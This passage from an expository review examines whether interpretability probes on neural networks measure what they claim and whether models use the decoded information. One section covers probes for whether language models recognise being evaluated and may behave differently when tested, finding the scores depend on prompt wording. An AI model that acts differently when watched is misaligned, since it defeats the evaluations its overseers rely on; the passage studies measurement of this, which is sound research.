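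Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes were sensitive. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting. Checking that a probe responds to its target didn't identify the sensitive probes either. On the restaurant reviews, all the most accurate probes responded fully to edits about the service, regardless of how they responded to edits about the food.

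The results for "I" and "we" show that the sensitivity came from the training data. In ordinary Amazon reviews these words barely predict sentiment, since they occur in 66% of the negative reviews and 68% of the positive ones. The probes relied on them because they correlated with sentiment in the training data. When Klein removed that correlation, the systematic shifts mostly disappeared.

When the target and the irrelevant feature are correlated in the training data, an easy partial remedy is to choose the probe that does best on examples where they disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. For the restaurant reviews, this lowered the sensitivity of the chosen Qwen probe from 0.69 to 0.54. Allowing probes that first remove the irrelevant feature from the activations lowered it to 0.34. Accuracy fell by about one point or less.

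The edits are the weakest part of the study. The judges accepted only 41% of the edits to the restaurant reviews, and replacing "not good" with "bad" may strengthen an opinion as well as remove a negation. The method can also detect dependence only on features that someone has thought to name. Klein therefore treats passing such tests as necessary evidence for a probe but does not call it construct validity.

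### A score that follows the wording of the prompt

A language model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, so several groups have looked for signs of this recognition in activations. They build a difference-in-means probe from prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then score the model by how well the probe separates other examples of evaluations and ordinary use. Two published studies compared these scores across models of different sizes and found opposite trends.

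*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* traces the disagreement to the wording of the prompts. Valentin Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. On four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, scores rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15. The correlations between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which includes the correlations from both published studies. With one of the evaluation wordings, changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

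When Noël split the test items in half, the trend for a given wording was much the same in both halves. This is evidence that the trend isn't just noise, even though there were only four models. The direction was even more stable. Two directions from the same pair of wordings and different items had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means they point exactly the same way, but for two different pairs of wordings the cosine was 0.37. A researcher who kept to one wording and varied the items would think the measurement was excellent and miss how much it depends on the wording.

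A measurement's reliability therefore depends on what one varies when repeating it. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for psychological tests, divides the variance in scores among its sources. Here, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The theory also gives a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how well a design distinguishes the things it compares, with 0.80 as a conventional target. A design with one wording reached 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, because the ranking of the models changes with the wording. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

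Validity is also a problem because the usual test set compares multiple-choice questions about the model with real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two groups almost perfectly, so a direction that tracks prompt format will also get a high score. When Noël scrambled the labels that define the direction, the direction still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores in one of the studies.

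The main figures come from four models in one family. The same pattern appeared in two other families, but the coefficient ranged across families from 0.012 to 0.263. One of the published trends also held up when Noël corrected for picking the best layer, though he couldn't run the stronger checks on it. These results don't settle whether models represent being evaluated.

### A phase transition in the apparatus

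Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, describes a very precise measurement that mostly reflected the instrument, not the model. The instrument is a ring of tokens. A language model repeatedly replaces each token with one predicted from the neighbours on either side, so its output becomes its input. To see how the ring behaves, one runs two copies that differ in a single token, with the same random numbers. Any further difference must come from that token, and it either spreads or dies out.

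Vera Zúñiga found that the ring of a model called Pythia-410m switched abruptly from one behaviour to the other at a temperature between 0.4343 and 0.4391 (temperature controls how random a model's choices are). The switch's mathematical form matched directed percolation, a well-known kind of phase transition in physics, and for four months it looked like a discovery about language models.

In fact, the ring was filling with newline characters. At low temperatures the model almost always picks its most likely token, and from most starting points this led to a newline surrounded by more newlines. Adding one token that marks the start of a text reduced the share of the most common token from 74% to 24%. The ring requires a model to fill gaps using the words on both sides, and models trained to do this showed no transition. The effect can't occur in ordinary text generation, because the model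 never replaces a token it has written.

Vera Zúñiga proposes a general test in which one varies the model while keeping the apparatus fixed, then varies the apparatus while keeping the model fixed, and sees when the reading changes. We learn nothing about the model from a quantity that depends only on the apparatus, however precisely we can measure it.

The rate at which differences spread was −0.02 at step 256 of Pythia-410m's training and +0.07 at step 512, and it was positive in all 48 runs after the sign changed. The apparatus was the same throughout, so the change must have come from the model. But when Vera Zúñiga used the same rate to rank ten different models, the order changed with the random seed. The validity of a measurement therefore depends on how it is used. This rate is informative about one model's development but useless for comparing models.

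GPT-2 medium did not freeze in the same ring, so the transition depends on a quirk of the model as well as on the apparatus. The controls still rule out the interpretation that matters most, that the transition reflects how these models process ordinary text.

### When two models look alike

Similarity between models raises the same problem, because there are many ways to define it. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, increasingly capable models converge towards a shared representation, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence uses an index called mutual k-nearest neighbours. One shows the image model n pictures and the language model their captions. For each item, one lists the k items whose activations are closest to it in each model, and calculates the share of the list that the two models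 have in common:

S = average over items of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

If k is 10 and the lists share three items on average, S is 0.3.

The index ignores how far away the neighbours are. Suppose one model places a dog, a wolf and a car along a line at 0, 1 and 10, and another places them at 0, 4 and 10. In both, the dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbour, and the car's nearest neighbour is the wolf. With k = 1, S has its maximum value of 1, although the wolf is four times as far from the dog in the second model as in the first.

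*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a correction that Fabian Gröger and colleagues published earlier that year. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled which caption went with which picture, found the best match again, and counted only similarity above that level. After this correction, several indices that compare the overall arrangement of items largely stopped rising with model size, but mutual nearest neighbours still rose. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge in their local neighbourhoods.

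You and colleagues noticed that mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas the indices that lost their trend are global and depend on numerical values. To separate these two differences, they built a global index that ignores distances. In each model, it finds the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, then counts the links that the two models share. They applied both indices to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The global index also tended to rise with model size, and it ranked the pairs almost the same way as the local one (a rank correlation of 0.968).

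They then made distances count. Each shared neighbour or link received a weight

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. The second column below, which is simple arithmetic, gives the weight when the distances differ by 10%. The others give the share of the original similarity that remained.

| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Local index | Global index |
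|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable because the formula can only reduce the score. More importantly, similarity also rose less with model size as τ became smaller. So larger models agree more about which items belong together, but there is much weaker evidence that they come to agree about the distances between them. The claim that "representations converge" is therefore incomplete unless it names the index, because part of the result depends on it.

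Neuroscientists who compare networks with brains have a similar difficulty. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, discuss a popular method that records how differently a system responds to each pair of images and then compares the network's table of differences with the brain's. Researchers can calculate these differences with correlations, cosines or ordinary distances. They rarely justify their choice, though it can change how similar the systems appear. Grujičić and Illari also doubt that agreement on such a measure would show that the network and the brain recognise objects by the same mechanism.

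### Checking an instrument when nothing better exists

People can check the service probe by reading a review and judging whether it praises the service. Nobody has comparable access to a language model's "wellbeing" or to its awareness of being tested, so it is unclear how to validate a probe for either.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which once posed the same problem. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells their history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which Grujičić and Illari recommend as a lesson in how complicated measurement is. To make a simple thermometer, one marks the level of the fluid in freezing and in boiling water and divides the space between into equal degrees. This assumes that the fluid expands evenly as it warms. To check that assumption, one would have to know the true temperatures in between, which requires a thermometer. This mattered in practice because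 mercury, alcohol and air thermometers gave different readings between freezing and boiling.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tried to evaluate thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he varied the density of the air. This gave Regnault good reason to prefer air thermometers, but their consistency didn't prove that air expands evenly as temperature rises.

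William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. With James Joule, he estimated how far real air thermometers departed from this definition. Their experiments relied on ordinary thermometers, but a rough instrument can be good enough to support a theory later used to correct it, so the reasoning was not viciously circular. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

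Interpretability researchers are at an early stage of something similar. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) wanted to know whether language models give meaningful answers when asked to rate their own states, such as how happy they are, from 0 to 9. They needed a separate measure of the same states, so they built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. They made each probe from the difference between a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad.

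Then they tested the probes without using the ratings. They steered each model by adding the probe's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote a response. Another language model judged which of the two responses sounded happier, and it was right between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state, with a median of 82%. They also told the models to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, removed the instruction, and applied the probe to the response. Scores differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant for 31.

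With these probes, Martorell and Bianchi found that the ratings were a poor measure of the model's state before the question. Even where the two were clearly related, the probe's score explained only 2.0% of the variance in the rating when measured over the preceding response, compared with 13.6% when measured after the question. Asking the question shifted the probe's score by a median of about three standard deviations, as did a neutral question about the length of the last response. The rating was most strongly related to the probe for the state being rated in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

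Steering is useful evidence because it checks the probe against behaviour instead of against more labels, but a direction for cheerful language would pass that test too. Instructing the models to sound happy adds less, since it closely resembles how the researchers made the probes. Neither test shows whether a probe responds only to its target, and Klein's service probes responded to the food as well as the service. The probes in *Don't Ask* clearly measure something that affects how a model writes, but whether "wellbeing" is the right name for it is still open.

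### Are careful controls enough?

When people can label a property independently, as they can with parts of speech or opinions about service, experiments seem largely enough to catch these errors without a theory. Straightforward experiments with random networks, shuffled labels, edited texts and varied prompts exposed most of the errors above. Regnault also ruled out mercury by experiment.

It is less convincing for a model's internal states, because every control requires deciding what the measurement should ignore. Klein could treat the food as irrelevant because everyone knows that it differs from the service. With a wellbeing probe, it is unclear whether cheerful language is a nuisance to remove or part of what wellbeing in a language model would consist of. More controls won't settle this, and neither will comparisons with random networks, since a probe can score higher on the trained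 model than on any random network and still be mislabeled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls eliminating dead salmon a low bar.

How much theory is necessary depends on how one defines validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. For the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. Cronbach and Meehl define an attribute by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other attributes and to observable things. On their account, a test gains support when its scores show the relations the network predicts.

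Freiesleben prefers the nomological network for benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning. It makes researchers state what they mean by "reasoning" without requiring proof that a language model has reasoning as a real internal attribute. The same approach would suit probes. Before building a wellbeing probe, researchers could write down which events in a conversation should raise the score, which should leave it unchanged, and how it should relate to scores for interest or focus. They could use this modest theory to decide which controls to run, and revise it when the probe's scores didn't match its predictions. Freiesleben suggests starting from theories of human psychology, but allows that the network for language models may differ.

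## Does the network use the information a probe finds?

A network may not use the information a probe finds, even if the probe measures exactly what it is named for. Researchers usually test this by removing the information and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. A change is some evidence that the network used the information, but a lack of change is harder to interpret than it seems.

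### Properties the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy asked whether networks encode only the properties their task requires. They trained networks on natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected training examples in which a grammatical property, such as verb tense, always had the same value. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help the network choose between answers. Probes could still predict tense from the trained network's activations with accuracy well above chance.

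Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. "Walked" and "walks" have different embeddings, and nothing in the inference task required the network to remove the difference. A probe can therefore decode a property simply because training never removed it. In some artificial tasks, networks even preserved a property that the researchers had added to the data at random.

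During training, a model's predictions can also change without a matching change in what a probe can decode. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fitted probes to two Pythia models at 19 points in their training. Early on, the models' predictions came to resemble the overall frequencies of words, regardless of context. The resemblance peaked at step 256 for the smaller model and step 128 for the larger one, and then faded. But probes could still read a word's frequency from the activations about as well as before. The later models may still use frequency along with many other kinds of information, but nobody could tell from the probes' scores that the predictions had moved away from word frequencies.

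Information can also appear before the behaviour that needs it. In the smaller model, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's accuracy on a test of verb agreement rose fastest around step 1,400.

### Amnesic probing

Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg proposed in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) to make a network forget a property and see what it then gets wrong. They worked with BERT, whose task is to predict words in a sentence. For a property such as part of speech, the procedure has four steps:

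1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations at some layer.
2. Remove the directions the probe relies on from every activation. For a single direction w of length 1, this is h′ = h − (h·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations. If it still predicts the property, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
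4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and compare its predictions with the original ones.

The two reviews from the three-neuron classifier show why the third step is necessary. The favourable review had the activation (2, 1, 5) and the hostile one had (−1, −3, 1). After we remove the sentiment direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), they become (0.8, −0.6, 5) and (0.8, −0.6, 1). The original probe can no longer distinguish them, but a new one could by using the third neuron. If we also remove the direction (0, 0, 1), both become (0.8, −0.6, 0), and no probe of any kind can tell them apart.

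In the example, removing two of the three dimensions also erased nearly everything else the activations contained. For properties with many labels, Elazar and colleagues had to remove several hundred of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would damage the network even if it never used the property. They therefore added two controls. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much harm any removal of that size does. In the second, they gave the correct labels back to the network and let its last part adapt to them. If performance recovers, the network was probably missing the property itself rather than other information erased with it.

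Removing information about parts of speech made BERT much worse at predicting words. Removing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, although probes predicted these boundaries well. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much removing that property would affect BERT's predictions.

The procedure guarantees only that linear probes can't find the information. BERT's later layers are nonlinear, so they might still have recovered some of it, just as a probe with two hidden units can recover an exclusive-or that a linear probe can't.

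### Depth in a string of brackets

With real language, nobody knows exactly which properties a network needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Depth is the number of brackets open after each symbol, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs.

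Depth and distance were both decodable, but depth more so. In the main model, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. The distance probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distance and were less accurate than always guessing the average distance.

At closing brackets, the second layer put about 98% of its attention on the matching opener. When Sharma and colleagues blocked this single link between two tokens, accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link cost 1.4 points. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream cost nothing. For distance, the loss of accuracy depended on how many of the 64 dimensions they removed:

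| Dimensions removed | Loss, distance directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

The results for the random directions show that the network can't lose just any few dimensions without harm. Removing those directions presumably removed some of the information about bracket types, which removing the distance directions left mostly intact.

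This is good evidence that the network's final step doesn't use depth or distance, but earlier steps might. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the last layer and seem to have removed the directions there too, after the network had already computed attention. In a further test, they removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys, the numbers from which the network calculates where to attend. The share of attention on the correct opener then fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They don't report removing random directions for comparison in this test, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the network, but they conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the directions.

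Depth is also unlikely to affect their measure of accuracy much, because it counts whether the network predicts the right type of closing bracket, which depends on the opener. Depth would be useful for other predictions, since in the training data a bracket has to close once the string reaches its maximum depth, and a string can end only at depth zero.

### Taking a truth probe apart

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) began with a direction that the network does use. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had found in 2024 that a direction in several language models separates true statements from false ones. Tiwari and colleagues reproduced this result in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly, and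 removing it changed 18.1% of the answers.

They then asked which parts of the direction were responsible. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features, each with its own direction. The probe's reading is approximately

w·h ≈ sum over features of fᵢ (w·dᵢ),

where w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. One ranking ordered the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which is how closely they align with the probe. The other ordered them by gradient, which is how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 16 features in the two rankings had only two in common, and the top 200 had 22.

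Tiwari and colleagues removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. They also measured the relative change in the probe's own reading:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
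| Random | 0.8% | below 0.01 |

The features closest to the probe changed the probe's reading more than the features high in both rankings did, but they changed only half as many of the model's answers. Inspecting the probe's weights therefore doesn't show which features the model uses.

The fourth row limits this conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features by their activity as well as their direction. A feature that points exactly along the probe's direction contributes nothing to the probe's reading if it's never active, so w·dᵢ is a poor measure even of what the probe relies on. Removing the features that contributed most to the reading changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. In this case, the information the probe reads overlaps a good deal with the information the model uses.

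The difference between the groups was also smaller on new data. When the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, while an equal number high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%.

Calculating gradients for all features at once takes less computation than intervening on each one, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. In this experiment, the features with the largest gradients changed less than a third as many answers as those that the activity-based method chose. Wang and colleagues also use gradients, to measure how much of the training loss's sensitivity falls within the directions that encode a concept. They warn readers not to cite this measure as evidence that a model uses the concept.

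### Puzzles solved in hidden states

Removing a probe's direction has the smallest effect in a third study, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026). The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states, a slow high-level one and a fast low-level one. Rodrigues and Kang probed both states while the model solved Sudokus and mazes. Linear probes on the final high-level state predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, and with about 96% accuracy whether the model's route through a maze was valid. The main results don't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, so it's hard to say how impressive these figures are.

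Removing the probes' directions changed performance about as little as removing random directions. Ablating the entire high-level state at every step, however, reduced the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points.

Probe accuracy also did not show which state the network relied on. In mazes, probes could make accurate predictions about the route from either state. But Rodrigues and Kang found that, from the fifth step onward, replacing the low-level state with one from a different maze lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the high-level state had almost no effect until the last step.

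The researchers also tested sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 50 most active ones reduced Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones reduced it by 3.4. They suggest that the information the model depends on is spread widely across its states.

That may be right, but comparing one direction with a whole state can't establish it. A state has 512 dimensions for each cell of the puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang's formula removes only the probe's direction, as the first round of amnesic probing does. A second probe might have found the broken rules again, as one could with the two reviews. To show that the model ignores this information, they would need to remove all of it.

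### Why a null result is weak evidence

When removing information changes nothing, researchers can conclude that the network didn't use it, but only if the removal was complete. Marc Canby and colleagues, in later work cited by Tiwari and colleagues, add that the removal should also be selective, leaving unrelated information intact. These aims conflict because removing each additional direction makes the removal more complete but also takes out more unrelated information. Researchers can at least check for completeness by training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the altered activations and reporting how well the probes perform.

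The network may also hold the information in more than one place. Sharma and colleagues found an example when they extended their study to simple English sentences. They trained four networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth didn't drop to chance because it moved part of the information in its first layer. Blocking the link in both layers destroyed its performance too. Someone who tested only the second layer of the fourth network could have concluded that the link didn't matter.

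Transformers are especially likely to hold several copies of the same information, because attention can carry it from one token to several others. Erasing the information at one token leaves the copies at other tokens. Later components also sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have removed, which is known as self-repair.

A null result also depends on when researchers remove the property. Removing it after the network has used it has no effect, as with depth in the bracket networks. If they remove it very early, later layers may be able to compute it again from the input.

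Finally, researchers have to measure a behaviour that would show the damage. When Rodrigues and Kang ablated the high-level state in mazes, the share of cells that the model labelled correctly hardly changed, but the share of valid routes fell by 32.5 percentage points. One wrong cell can break a route but barely affects an average over hundreds of cells.

Null results are still informative when new probes can't find the information after the removal, an intervention of similar size elsewhere does change the behaviour, and researchers state how large an effect they could have missed. A careful report would then say that removing the linearly decodable information about depth at this layer changed this behaviour by less than a specified amount. The claim that the network doesn't use depth is much broader than this evidence supports.

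### When decoding and causal effect coincide

The truth direction in Gemma is a fairly clear case of a probe finding something that a model uses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report another in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. They computed a direction as the difference between the average embedding of the model's text tokens and that of its image tokens, then removed this direction while the model worked on text-only problems.

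Removing the direction at the sixth layer reduced accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task, which asks whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Accuracy on logic puzzles with "true", "false", "and" and "or" rose by 5.6 points. Over the first eight layers, none of 20 random directions had as selective an effect, even when the researchers scaled them to remove as much of the activation. A probe restricted to the same direction also reached its highest accuracy, 100%, at the sixth layer, so decodability and causal effect seem to peak at the same layer.

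However, that probe only predicted whether a problem came from the navigation task or the logic task. The two use such different words that a probe on the full activation got every example right at all 32 layers. Even at the sixth layer, the special direction predicted the task only about one standard deviation better than the average random direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained probes on navigation problems alone. From the full activation at the sixth layer, a probe could tell whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start with 84% accuracy, against 67% for guessing. But the direction they had removed predicted poorly where the route ended, so the fact that removing it impairs navigation doesn't show that the network uses the position information the probe found.

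The size of the drop raises a further doubt. Accuracy on navigation fell from 42% to about 14%, although random guessing would be right about half the time. Losing spatial information should leave accuracy near that level, so the model must also have changed how it answered, perhaps by favouring the wrong option or giving no usable answer.

In other models in the study, how well a probe worked along a direction didn't predict the effect of removing that direction. In one called BAGEL, a probe along a similar direction distinguished navigation from logic with 73% accuracy, significantly better than random directions, but removing the direction didn't selectively harm navigation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the corresponding direction impaired a task about the arrangement of coloured objects far more than removing random ones did, even though a probe along it distinguished navigation from logic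 with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Researchers who used such a probe to decide where to intervene would have missed one of the most important directions in the model.

### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists faced the same question earlier, since they too train classifiers to predict what a person is seeing from patterns of brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein reject a common assumption that they call the decoder's dictum: if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents the information. They argue that a classifier can exploit any difference between patterns, including differences that the rest of the brain doesn't use. Using only linear classifiers doesn't solve the problem, because their success shows that other neurons could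 easily extract the information, but not whether they do.

Researchers can't usually delete a chosen piece of information from a healthy person's brain. Ritchie and his co-authors instead suggest testing whether the classifier predicts behaviour. A classifier divides the space of activity patterns with a boundary, say between animals and objects, and patterns closer to the boundary are more ambiguous. If the brain uses the same information to categorise pictures, people should respond faster to pictures whose patterns lie far from the boundary.

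Tijl Grootswagers, Radoslaw Cichy and Thomas Carlson applied this test in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (2018). They could decode the category of a picture from activity throughout the visual regions of the brain. In some of those regions, but not all, the classifier also predicted how people categorised the pictures. The prediction was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. Many of the areas with decodable information had no detectable connection to the task.

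The same test works for a neural network. One could check whether the review classifier is less confident about reviews close to the sentiment probe's boundary. This avoids the damage that ablation does, but it can only show a correlation, because mixed reviews may lie close to the boundary and also be hard to classify for some unrelated reason. A correlation may be the best evidence available in a brain, but researchers can follow it with an intervention when they study a network.

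### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brings these tests together in an account of what it takes for a network to represent something. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding doesn't offer a new theory of representation. She takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and asks how one could test each of them in a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property if

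- it carries information about the property (Information),
- the system uses this information to perform its task (Use), and
- it could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input (Misrepresentation).

Her example is a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT represents parts of speech.

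An ordinary probe tests for Information. Meeting this condition rules out very little, as the networks that still encoded tense demonstrate.

Harding tests for Use with an intervention called "ablate", which removes the information about the property from the activations, to see whether BERT's judgements of grammar get worse. Ideally, the intervention would remove the information in the form the later layers use and leave everything else unchanged. Nobody knows that form in advance, so experimenters have to use probes as substitutes for the later layers. A single probe may decode the property differently from the network, so the ideal ablation would stop every previously successful probe from working. Real experiments can only approximate this. If BERT's judgements get worse, and more so than in a control condition, its use of parts of speech helps to explain its successes.

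For Harding, an activation misrepresents a property when it leads the later layers to treat the input as though it had a label that it doesn't have. The activation for "waltzes" would be wrong if it made the later layers process the word as a verb. The corresponding intervention, "correct", changes the activation to indicate the true label. If BERT then accepted the sentence, that would be good support for the researcher's explanation. If BERT still rejected it, the mistake would probably be somewhere else.

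The third condition is stricter than the second. The truth direction in Gemma meets the first two, since it separates true statements from false ones and removing it changes the model's answers. But in one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statements were true. This would happen whether the direction carried the model's judgement of each statement or merely pushed answers towards "True". To distinguish these possibilities, one could find statements that lie on the wrong side of the direction, move only those to the right side, and check whether the model then treats them like other statements with the same truth value.

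Such a test also avoids some of the weaknesses of ablation. It replaces one value with another that the network might normally compute, so the later layers receive something they can still process. Researchers can also predict specifically how the output should change, whereas with ablation they can predict only that performance will get worse. If the output does not change, the result is still ambiguous, because the network may hold another copy of the original value.

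Harding suggests that researchers can treat the three conditions as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. She doesn't treat them as a strict definition, because philosophers disagree about the details. Some deny, for example, that an activation misrepresents anything if the network is working normally and has met an unusual input. Researchers also have to specify the task, because Use is always relative to one. A model could use information about parts of speech to judge grammar but not use it to answer a question about history. Specifying the task is not straightforward for a language model, because its developers train it first to predict text and then often on something else, and people also give it tasks that no one trained it for.

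## Is a causal effect already an explanation?

When removing or replacing a piece of information changes a network's output, researchers still have to find out what the network does with that information.

### What an intervention leaves open

The common interventions support slightly different conclusions. If ablating a component changes the behaviour, the network depended on that component. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, though perhaps only at values that no real input would produce. Patching uses values from a real run, and a successful patch shows that those values can carry a difference between two inputs through to the output. Hu and colleagues point out that patching results can also vary with how researchers alter the input for the other run and how they score the output.

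An effect of this kind establishes that a component is causally relevant, but not what its causal role is. Suppose that sentiment counts as direct evidence in one version of the review classifier and sets the weight of complaints in another. If s is the value along the sentiment direction and c is the number of complaints, the first version's score might be s + 1 − c and the second's 2 − (2 − s)c, with "recommended" as the verdict for any score above zero. A patch that changes s from 2 to −3 has these effects on the score:

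| Complaints | Sentiment as direct evidence | Sentiment sets the weight of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 → −2 | 2 → 2 |
| 1 | 2 → −3 | 2 → −3 |
| 2 | 1 → −4 | 2 → −8 |

If every test review contains one complaint, the two versions respond identically, no matter how many reviews the researchers try. A review without complaints distinguishes them, because the patch reverses the verdict in one version and has no effect in the other.

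Similarly, neuroscientists used lesions, drugs and electrical stimulation to show that neurons that respond to faces contribute to face perception, but they still had to work out what those neurons compute.

### From use to mechanism

Hu and colleagues list questions that lead from an observation to a mechanism. After establishing that a network uses some information, researchers should ask what operation a component performs on it, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks or conditions. The answers may lead them to start again, for instance with a group of neurons instead of a single one. A single study needn't cover every step.

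An experiment on zebra finches illustrates the difficulty with causal roles. When researchers suddenly silenced a brain region involved in song, the birds' singing broke down at once, but permanent lesions to the region impaired singing only temporarily. The silencing alone would suggest that the birds need this region to sing, yet they can recover their song without it. The results differ because sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

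When part of a frozen network is ablated, the network can't relearn a skill as an animal might, but other parts can compensate within the same run and hide some of the damage. Tom McGrath and colleagues described backup behaviour that is normally dormant and appears only when a component is missing. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later ablated attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and reported in 2024 that the amount of self-repair varied from input to input.

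Components can also mask each other's effects without any repair. Suppose two components each add 3 to the score for "recommended", and any score above 2 is enough for that verdict. Removing either component leaves the verdict unchanged, but removing both reverses it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If the second component were a backup, it would add 0 in normal use and 3 once the first was removed. Removing the first component would leave the verdict unchanged in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by measuring what the second component adds before and after the removal.

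Intervening on several components at once can also reveal how they depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on each side of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two sides are partly redundant but connected, so that either can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

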